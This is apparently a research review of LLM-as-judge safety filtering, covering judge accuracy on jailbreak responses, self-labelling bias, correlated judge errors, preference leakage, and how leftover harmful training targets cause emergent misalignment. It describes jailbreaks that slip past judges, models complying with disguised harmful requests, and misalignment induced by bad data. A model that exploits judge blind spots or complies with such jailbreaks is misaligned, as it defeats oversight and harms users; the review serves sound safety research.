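The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On responses to undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for Gemma 3 27B. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful did not help much. For Llama-3.1-8B's responses to one attack, another classifier, JailJudge, ranked a random harmful response above a random harmless one only 48% of the time. The best figure for any attack on that model was 64%.

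Accuracy also varied by topic. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of that rise is probably luck, because the researchers chose those requests by looking at the results.

However, people labelled only the responses that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save money, since most jailbreak attempts end in an obvious refusal, but it also removed the easy cases. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10 of 900 plain refusals and 60 of 100 harmless responses that look harmful. Its false-alarm rate is 7% overall, but it would be 60% in a study of only those 100 harmless responses.

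The labels therefore tell us a lot about false alarms on responses that look harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the time when it flagged one. (The paper attaches the 78% to the harmful responses, but its description of the scores, which become rarer as they get more severe, fits the counts.)

The study is much less informative about misses, because nobody read the responses that StrongREJECT cleared. It can show whether the other four judges catch harmful responses that StrongREJECT also caught, but not how many get past StrongREJECT, or past all five. In a regeneration loop, the harmful responses that the judge misses end up in the training data.

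One attack the researchers describe varies a request repeatedly until a judge flags the output as harmful, and many of its apparent successes were false alarms. In the example they highlight, this attack had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards. A regeneration loop retries until the judge rates a response as safe, so it probably collects harmful responses that the judge missed, just as the attack collects false alarms.

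### Disagreement over topics, languages and policies

Judges also disagree with each other more about some subjects than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six general-purpose models answer yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o-mini's responses. Some of the responses gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Others answered requests about violence, self-harm and crime. The table shows the results in English. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works for more than two judges. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

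| Question | Advice and decisions: agreement | Advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |

The judges agreed well about refusals of violent requests, but no better than chance about whether financial and similar advice was safe. Much of that disagreement was over whether a language model should give such advice at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 held that it should not and called most of the advice unsafe, while other judges accepted it. No people labelled these responses, so the study can't show which judges were right.

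Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages. For violence and crime, alpha on the safety question fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, although raw agreement stayed at about 90%. Translation software errors may explain some of the drop. In one case, a judge called a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe even though that warning was missing there too.

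The wording of a judge's instructions can change its labels. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the prompt, the model labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. Most of the variation came from small differences in phrasing, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

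Copyright probably explains most of the variation between prompts. A quarter of the requests were about copyright, and for those the share labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points. For every other topic, including chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime, it varied by 5.4 points or less. Zhang had no human labels either, so it is unknown which prompt was the most accurate.

Judge errors are harder to fix when a developer's safety policy is unusual, because judges often fail to follow it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new definitions of safety. One counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the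 new definitions, but they changed only about 5%. Removing the ordinary definition barely changed their accuracy, which suggests that they had not been relying on it.

The judges could mostly follow an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. They also followed the new definitions more than twice as well when told to sort prompts into classes 1 and 2, with no mention of safety. So they could apply the rules, but training had given them a fixed definition of "safe". Most of these tests used requests, though Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern for responses.

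This weakens the case for simply showing the judge the policy, as deliberative alignment does. That approach should still work well if the policy resembles the ones AI companies already use. The health company in CourtGuard, which wants to allow wellness advice but forbid diagnosis, would need to check that the judge had adopted its rule. Calling the labels 1 and 2 is easy to try.

### Where judges agree with people

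Other recent studies found that judges agree closely with people. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses from five models made by other companies, because a judge may favour models from its own family. A human annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement between the annotator and the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on whether a response gave usable harmful help and 0.91 on whether it was a refusal. Kappa for harmful help was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 for text that mixed the two.

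The kappa of 0.86 is strong evidence that a good general-purpose judge can recognise ordinary harmful compliance in more than one language. The sample deliberately included extra harmful responses, so a judge that missed most of them could not have scored so well. But there was only one annotator, and we can't tell from the kappa how many of the remaining errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

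Zhou and colleagues also compared Claude with GPT-4o on 250 responses. The two judges agreed on 95.2% of them (kappa 0.67). One flagged 21 responses and the other flagged 19, which implies that only 14 were flagged by both. The overall rate of harm would be almost the same with either judge, but a developer who switched from one to the other would change the verdict on about a third of the flagged responses.

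*IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports similarly high agreement in three Indian languages. Kappa between the judge and native speakers on safe/unsafe labels was 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *Chain of Risk* (2026) examined 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers, and found a kappa between judges and people of 0.71 for the reasoning and 0.74 for the answers. The judges in that study agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

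Agreement between human annotators is a useful baseline for a judge model, because no judge can agree with both of two annotators who contradict each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa between the judge and six annotators was 0.71, only slightly below the 0.76 between pairs of annotators. Part of the apparent judge error in such studies is therefore uncertainty about the right answer.

### Why the results differ

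Agreement tends to be high when the answer is visible in the response. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.20 when they rated its psychological grounding on a five-point scale. The judge models also did well on refusals and poorly on grounding.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of responses to users with signs of psychosis, found the same kind of spread. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.97 with human experts on whether a response failed to refer the user to help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusions. The second question may matter more to the user, and a judge has to answer many more questions like it when checking safe completions than when checking refusals.

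Shared instructions also help people and judges agree. The annotators in *IndicSafeEval* used the same policy and scoring guidelines as the judge. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested GPT-4o in the same three languages and found lower kappas, from 0.65 to 0.69. By topic, kappa ranged from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. That study also had a separate label for ambiguous cases, which gives people and judges more ways to disagree, so the guidelines probably don't explain the whole difference.

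The choice of judge probably also matters. Several of the best results come from recent general-purpose models, and many of the worst come from small classifiers. But the tests differed so much that the judges alone can't explain the gap. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced both the kappa of 0.86 and the large swings between prompts. Zhou and colleagues tested requests involving physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violence, but had no copyright category, where the wording of the prompt had by far the largest effect.

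The most important difference between the studies may be how researchers selected responses. Zhou and colleagues tested a broad sample with extra harmful responses, which included many clear cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only responses that had already triggered one judge, and Yang and colleagues used disguises that hid the harm from both the judges and the models answering. A safety-trained author's drafts for plain requests are closer to Zhou and colleagues' sample. Drafts for the hard jailbreaks that a loop retries most often may be closer to Yang and colleagues', and a low miss rate on plain requests doesn't guarantee a low one on hard jailbreaks.

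## When the author and the judge are the same model

A developer who already has a strong author model can save money by having it judge its own drafts, as Shi and colleagues did with GPT-4. This is self-labelling, and the term also covers close relatives, such as two sizes of one company's model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns of a conflict of interest when a model or its close relative evaluates safety-filtered versions of itself. The argument against self-labelling runs as follows:

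1. The judge has the same idea of harm as the author.
2. It makes mistakes on the same items.
3. It favours text that it wrote itself.
4. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that a draft is harmless.

The conclusion doesn't depend on all three premises. If the judge reliably missed the harm that the author failed to avoid, its approval would be weak evidence that a response is safe, even without a bias toward its own text.

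### Recognising harm and avoiding it

The best reply is that a model may recognise harm better than it avoids producing it. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 500 harmful requests disguised with a jailbreak. Each model responded to the requests and, separately, classified them as harmful or safe. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct classified all of them as harmful but resisted only 21% when responding. Almost all the models showed this kind of gap. A likely reason is that a jailbreak gives the model another task to complete, while the classification prompt is a direct question about harm.

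Ding and colleagues turned the gap into a training method. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, then labels the request and each response. The labels determine the reward:

| Model's label for the request | Model's label for its own response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether each safe response suits the request. If a response doesn't, the reward changes sign, which discourages off-topic answers and needless refusals. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these rewards. No person or outside model labels anything during training.

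A GPT-based grader measured the attack success rate over four jailbreaks, the same four that supplied the training prompts.

| Model | No added training | Fine-tuned on responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 6% | 0% |

The last two columns show that a model's own labels can be good enough to remove nearly all the harm that an outside grader finds. The columns differ in both training method and data source, so they aren't evidence that a model's own labels beat Claude's. Ding and colleagues report that the protection extended to jailbreaks the models had not trained on.

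The reward can be wrong in the way the argument against self-labelling implies. If the model mistakes a disguised harmful request for a harmless one and also judges its own harmful answer to be safe, the answer earns 0.5 instead of −1. The published figures show how often untrained models made the first mistake. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81% of the requests harmfully. It recognised the request as harmful in 62 of those 81 cases and failed to in the other 23%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share it failed to recognise was 38% (13 of 34).

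They also allow a rough test of whether the two kinds of failure occur together. Llama failed to recognise 38% of the requests it answered harmfully but only 23% of those it answered safely, as the argument predicts. For Qwen the pattern was reversed, at 23% and 32%. Both comparisons concern requests, but the judge in a regeneration loop labels responses. A model that can identify a question as being about explosives may still be unable to judge whether its own vague answer gives material help.

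### A shared idea of harm

An author and a judge with the same parameters almost certainly have related ideas of harm. Different instructions can make those ideas differ somewhat, but Alloula and colleagues found that judges tend to keep applying the definition of safety they learned in training even when a developer supplies a different one.

When the author and the judge share a standard, this is a problem only where the standard is wrong. If the model is too strict about financial advice, for example, it will write refusals and then approve them, and the student trained on them will over-refuse. Where the model is too lax, it will likewise write and approve harmful responses.

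*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports what looks like a case of the second kind. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 messages to simulated users in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. A model from each company then scored all the messages from 0 to 5. The Google judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the most lenient. It flagged a failure in 9.7% of turns involving a crisis, compared with 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also gave an exemplary rating to a reply to a user who had the means of self-harm at hand.

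Gemini was the most lenient judge, and it also wrote the messages that the other judges rated lowest. They gave its messages an average of 3.16, while the published averages imply about 4.2 for everyone else's. Gemini's messages therefore had the greatest need for a strict judge. This is only one case among three models, and the other judges may have been too harsh. However, a psychologist who scored 173 of the messages also rated crisis handling nearly two points lower than Gemini did.

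### Mistakes on the same items

Even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

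Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can be expected to agree on errors more often than if they chose at random. But that doesn't explain why models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

A harm label has only two values, so two judges that both get an item wrong always agree. For a filter, it matters how often they are wrong on the same items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that covers this case and works like Cohen's kappa, except that the agreement expected by chance depends on the models' accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually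 agree 91% of the time, the measure is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers to hard exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The test resembles a harm filter in that the judge labels one response at a time.

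Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A developer who uses one company's best model to write responses and another company's best model to judge them may therefore get a less independent judge than they expect.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. A decision model is a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The paper compares two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three general-purpose judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on essays, conversations and other texts that people had already scored.

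The researchers then looked at 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The three general-purpose judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors.

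These percentages probably overstate the problem for harm labels. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items that had also divided the human raters, so some may be defensible answers. The closest match to a harm label was a set of yes-or-no criteria for medical chatbots' replies. There the judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, which is a smaller overlap but still almost twice the 24.8% expected by chance. No jury that combined the judges' votes was reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

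### Two judges that each miss 20%

Suppose a developer accepts a draft only if two judges label it harmless, and each judge misses 20% of harmful drafts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful drafts.

Now suppose that 15% of harmful drafts are of a kind that neither judge recognises. Both judges miss all of these. Each judge's overall miss rate is still 20%, so it must miss 5 of every 85 other harmful drafts, or 5.9%. If those misses are independent, both judges miss 0.059², or about 0.35%, of the other drafts. In total they both miss

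0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0035 = 15.3%

The next table shows the residual harm that the earlier formula gives at these rates, for a prompt with a 60% chance of producing a harmful draft. Each judge rejects 5% of harmless drafts, independently of the other.

| Filter | Harmful drafts missed | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 24% |
| Two judges with independent mistakes | 4% | 6% |
| Two judges with a common blind spot | 15.3% | 20% |

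When the two judges share a blind spot, the second catches less than a quarter of the harmful drafts that the first missed, and it almost doubles the false alarms. Testing each judge separately would not distinguish this pair from a pair without a shared blind spot, because every judge misses 20% of harmful drafts. A developer would have to count the harmful drafts that both judges miss.

### Does a judge favour its own text?

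Many studies have found that judge models prefer their own answers, but a judge that wrote the better answer is right to prefer it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answers were correct. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, judging each pair twice with the order swapped.

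Strong judges mostly had good reason to prefer their own answers. In pairs of mathematics answers where exactly one was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right almost 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. The 86% is more worrying for a safety filter, which exists to catch the author's bad drafts.

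At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replied that figures like this one lack a control. If a judge answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, and it may struggle to judge anyone's answer. Their control works like this:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a rival model got right.
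2. Measure the probability that the judge prefers its own wrong answer to the rival's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, and measure the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

Only the remainder counts as self-preference, because the judge has no answer of its own to prefer in step 3. For tasks like translation, an answer is "wrong" if a panel of other models rates it worse than the rival's. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers with a probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of 34.1%. That leaves 20 points of self-preference, an estimate based on only 20 problems. Llama-3.2-3B had a remainder of −5.1 points, so it preferred other models' wrong answers slightly more often than its own.

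Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the self-preference measured across 37,448 comparisons to the judges' uncertainty, leaving 10.4% unexplained. The unexplained part is much larger for some of the bigger models, including 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favour their own wrong answers less when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. After controlling for uncertainty, this benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models got worse.

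The control is good evidence that judges are less biased towards themselves than earlier studies suggested, but it is much weaker support for self-labelling. A judge that accepts a harmful draft because it can't recognise the harm does the same damage as one that accepts it because it sounds familiar. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results using only third-model answers that matched the judge's own wrong answer. Who wrote the mistake seems to matter little, so drafts from a different model that makes the same mistakes would get past the judge almost as easily.

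### Self-preference in safety scores

In most of these tests, the judge picks the better of two answers, so the results don't show how often a harm judge misses harmful responses. A bias can also appear when a judge scores one response at a time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference when judges scored answers against a rubric. The few studies that tested for the effect in safety or medical judgements have had conflicting results.

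Keeman and Keeman report the largest effect, with Gemini scoring its own messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. The OpenAI and Anthropic judges each scored their own about 0.12 points lower than the others did. But Gemini's scores for all 3,000 messages averaged 4.56, about 0.7 points above the other judges' average, so most of the 0.99-point gap is not specific to its own messages.

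The same correction changes the result for Claude, which scored all messages about 0.64 points lower than the other judges did, but its own only 0.12 points lower. It judged other models' messages more strictly than its own, although its own may have met its standards better. The Keemans, who offer their own judge model, treat Gemini's 0.99 as self-preference and Claude's −0.12 as mild self-criticism.

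*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked medical answers from their own exact model more favourably than other judges did. Giving every judge the same answers controls well for quality, but no physicians checked the rankings, so a judge may sometimes have been right about its own work. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong tendency for judges to report fewer failures in their own family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was the only judge. It was also the least stable judge and agreed least with people.

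*MHSafeEval*, the study of chatbot counsellors, reports no family effect either. Its researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relabel every counsellor's replies and compared its labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Gemini 2.5. The researchers reasoned that a judge biased towards its own family would have produced higher agreement for the OpenAI model.

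This test is weak because agreement does not measure leniency. Two judges could agree on 60% of the replies from each family while each called its own family's replies harmless whenever they disagreed. A count of how often each judge called each family's replies harmful would have been more informative. Agreement ranged from 41% to 62% across the eight counsellor models, so the choice of judge changed many labels, whatever the reason.

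### How much self-approval is worth

There is therefore only modest evidence that models generally favour their own text. The stronger objection to using the same model as author and judge is that it overlooks the same harms in both roles. How much damage that does depends on why the model wrote something harmful.

Take one of the judges with a blind spot from the earlier example. It misses all of the 15% of harmful drafts that fall in the blind spot and 5.9% of the rest, for a total of 20%. Now let the same model be the author, and suppose that its safety training prevents 90% of the harm it recognises but none of the harm in its blind spot. Of every 100 harmful drafts that it would have written without that training, it still writes 15 from the blind spot and 8.5 others. As the judge, it accepts all of the 15 and about 0.5 of the others. Its miss rate on its own harmful drafts is

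15.5 / 23.5 = 66%

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge's approval cuts the odds that a draft is harmful by only about 30%. If the judge caught these harmful drafts as often as it catches harmful drafts in general, its approval would cut the odds by a factor of nearly five. Good safety training makes the judge look worse here because the training removes the drafts that the judge could have caught.

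A different judge model with the same overall miss rate, but a blind spot unrelated to the author's, would accept about 4.7 of the 23.5 harmful drafts instead of 15.5. The studies of shared errors suggest that a real replacement would accept somewhere between 4.7 and 15.5.

If a jailbreak disguises requests well enough to defeat the author's training completely, the author writes all 100 harmful drafts, including 85 outside the blind spot, and its miss rate as a judge returns to 20%. This fits the results of Ding and colleagues, whose models could often identify a request as harmful but answered it anyway. Self-labelling is easiest to defend in that situation and hardest to defend for harm that the model does not classify as harmful, such as a warm but careless reply to someone in crisis.

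### Preference leakage

Using a related author and judge can also distort the evaluation of the student, even if the training data is clean. The student picks up the author's habits from the training targets, and the judge may then overrate the student for having them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect. It differs from self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own text, because here the judge scores the student's text.

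In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three author models compare the students' responses to new questions. For each pair of author models, the leakage score measures how much higher each student's win rate is when its own author judges than its average across both judges. If each of two students won 60% of comparisons when its own author judged and 40% when the other author judged, the score would be (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

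With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. So the effect can be large, but not every pair of judges shows it. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the author and the judge were related:

| Relation between author and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
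| Author trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The judges did not seem to recognise their students. When asked to identify them, the judges did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Style appears to account for much of the effect. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove their distinctive style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

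These experiments measured general quality, so how much leakage affects an attack success rate is unknown. Leakage was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on subjective ones. It may therefore be small when a judge only has to tell a plain refusal from full instructions, but could be larger when the judge scores safe completions, which require finer judgements. Leakage would make a student look safer than it is. Bianchi and colleagues had a similar worry when they used an OpenAI grader for students trained on OpenAI outputs.

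A judge can also influence the student by filtering its training data, even if the judge is unrelated to the model that wrote the data. In SHARD, Gemma-4-31B both filtered the training data and scored the students, so their high scores might partly have reflected its preferences. Two outside judges gave similar results, so a preference specific to Gemma is unlikely to explain the gains, but this check can't rule out a preference that all three judges share.

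## What leftover harm does to the trained model

Even when the author and the judge are unrelated, some harm gets into the training data. The judge may miss a plainly harmful target, such as a guide to secretly reading a sister's messages. Another target may give only a little harmful help, such as an overview of how people break into phones that includes a detail it should have left out. A target that every reader would call harmless can still pass on a trait of the author model, such as a habit of flattering the user, through small patterns in its wording.

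### How damage grows with the share of bad data

Most studies of bad training data use wrong advice instead of failed safety targets. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers from one field at a time and varied the share of incorrect answers. A judge model then rated the responses to about 100 new questions in the same field. These are the results for obviously incorrect training answers:

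| Incorrect training answers | Finance: dangerous responses | Health: dangerous responses | Law: dangerous responses | Code: poor or dangerous responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 75% | 51 | 51 | 37 | 29 |
| 90% | 72 | 71 | 87 | 49 |

Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about the low end of this range. In the abstract, they write that 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, and in the conclusion they extend this claim to safety. But in the results section they call the effects of the same percentages insignificant. The table supports the results section, at least for dangerous responses, which hardly increase until half of the data is incorrect.

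The judge rated 89 of GPT-4o's finance responses "excellent" before fine-tuning, but only 16 after fine-tuning on data with 10% incorrect answers. Nearly all the rest were still "good". Ouyang and colleagues never fine-tuned a version on correct answers alone, so the drop could come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the incorrect answers, for instance if the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own.

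Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety too. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on Dolly, a collection of everyday questions and answers, made three safety-trained models substantially more harmful. A study of contamination therefore needs to compare its models with one trained on clean data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a model, and trains the others on data in which harmful answers replace correct medical answers to the same questions.

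Bad data in one field can also make a model harmful in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the finance models unrelated questions, the judge rated no responses "evil" until more than half of the training answers were incorrect. At 90% incorrect, it rated 22.5% of responses evil. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found that the effect began somewhere between 25% and 75% bad data for insecure code and for subtly wrong health advice. The researchers warn that smaller shares could also cause it, because deliberate poisoning has worked with much less bad data.

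*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tested smaller shares, mixing between 1% and 20% harmful medical advice into the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. To bring out rare behaviour, Parekh generated text with a method that exaggerates the difference between the model before and after training. Even so, no harm appeared in the output until the share reached 7.5%, when 4 of 30 responses were harmful. The exact threshold means little with so few prompts, because a model that responds harmfully 5% of the time would still give 30 harmless responses in a row about one time in five.

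The model changed internally well before that. Parekh compared its hidden states before and after training, and the difference separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly when only 1% of the training data was bad. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text did not produce the same signal. The OpenAI study found that an internal feature linked to toxic personas became more active when 5% of the data was incorrect, before the model misbehaved in tests. A model can therefore pass a test of its output even after bad data has changed it internally.

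It is unclear how much these thresholds mean. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the judge, the cut-off score and the test questions, and some wrong answers may reflect lost knowledge instead of a changed disposition. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained this apparent effect.

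### From wrong advice to safety targets

Most of the filters in the earlier examples left fewer than 10% of targets harmful. That is below the thresholds, but the thresholds probably don't carry over to safety data, for two reasons.

First, wrong-advice data answers innocent questions badly, while a missed safety target complies with a request that the student should decline, and so trains the behaviour the developer wants to remove. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) offers some support for this distinction. The study placed example conversations in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and varied how many showed an assistant complying with harmful requests. The models reacted to compliance with truly harmful requests, not to the topic of the examples. It made little difference whether the harmless examples were general conversation or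 safe rewrites of harmful requests.

The other reason is that leftover harm is not spread evenly. In the earlier example of unlimited regeneration, 8.4% of all targets were harmful, but 80 of the 100 targets for jailbreak prompts were. A student trained on that data would be trained on mostly harmful responses to jailbreaks. An experiment that places 8% bad answers at random can't measure the effect of concentrating them in one type of prompt.

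Direct evidence of how leftover harmful answers affect the trained model is limited. Parekh cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that 10 to 100 harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training, but those examples made up the entire training set. A safety dataset also contains thousands of good targets, which train the model toward safe answers. Fang and colleagues' experiment with self-written safety data is closer to the usual case. Keeping the answers that the judge had flagged, instead of discarding them, made Llama only slightly more harmful. But the answers that the judge misses may do more or less damage than the ones it flags.

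### Targets that help a little

Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of obvious and subtle errors gives a rough idea of what mildly harmful targets might do. In legal advice, subtle errors did less damage than the same share of obvious ones. With 75% incorrect answers, the student gave 37 dangerous responses per 100 questions if the errors were obvious and 9 if they were subtle. At 50%, the figures were 6 and 0. In health advice, with 90% incorrect answers, subtle errors led to dangerous responses about as often as obvious ones did (39 of 50 responses, compared with 71 of 97). Ouyang and colleagues also report that subtle errors left the finance and legal models less aligned on unrelated questions than obvious errors did. At 90% incorrect data, the finance models' rate of evil responses was 38.9% for subtle errors and 22.5% for obvious ones.

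Judges probably miss a larger share of the subtly harmful targets, because subtle harm is harder to spot. If a target that helps a little does a quarter of the damage of one that gives full instructions, but the judge misses four times as many of them, the two kinds do equal damage in total. A filter with only two labels doesn't show this, because it counts every miss equally.

Partly helpful targets could also shift the student's limit on how much detail to give. A student trained on hundreds of overviews that each include one detail too many may learn that this level of detail is acceptable. None of the studies above trained a model on such targets, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect matters most for safe completions, which are meant to give partial help and so come closest to the limit.

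### Zero according to whom?

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (*No Safe Dose*, 2026) studied small amounts of contamination by training the same text-to-image model from scratch on collections of about eight million pictures that differed in the share of unsafe ones. LlavaGuard, a judge model for images, labelled both the training pictures and the generated ones. Each trained model received 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe pictures.

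| Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

This curve is nearly the opposite shape to the one for wrong advice. The first 1.2% of unsafe pictures adds four percentage points to the overall rate, while going from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one point. The kind of test may explain part of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues asked plain questions, and ordinary prompts showed no effect of contamination in the image models either. If a language model behaves the same way, a developer who tests the student only on undisguised requests could miss most of the damage.

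The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With equal amounts of training, the same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of eight million and 26.2% in a collection of one million. If this holds for text, a developer who can't find the last harmful targets could still dilute them by adding clean ones.

The zero in the table means only that LlavaGuard flagged nothing. Friedrich and colleagues ran three other judges on the same 7.85 million "safe" pictures. Of these, 0.1% were flagged as unsafe by all three judges, 1.0% by a majority, and 14.7% by at least one. The estimated contamination therefore depends on which judges label the pictures and how many must agree.

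The same is true of text. Every target that leaves a regeneration loop has passed the judge, so measuring residual harm with the same judge always gives zero, even at the error rates that left 24% of targets harmful in the earlier example.

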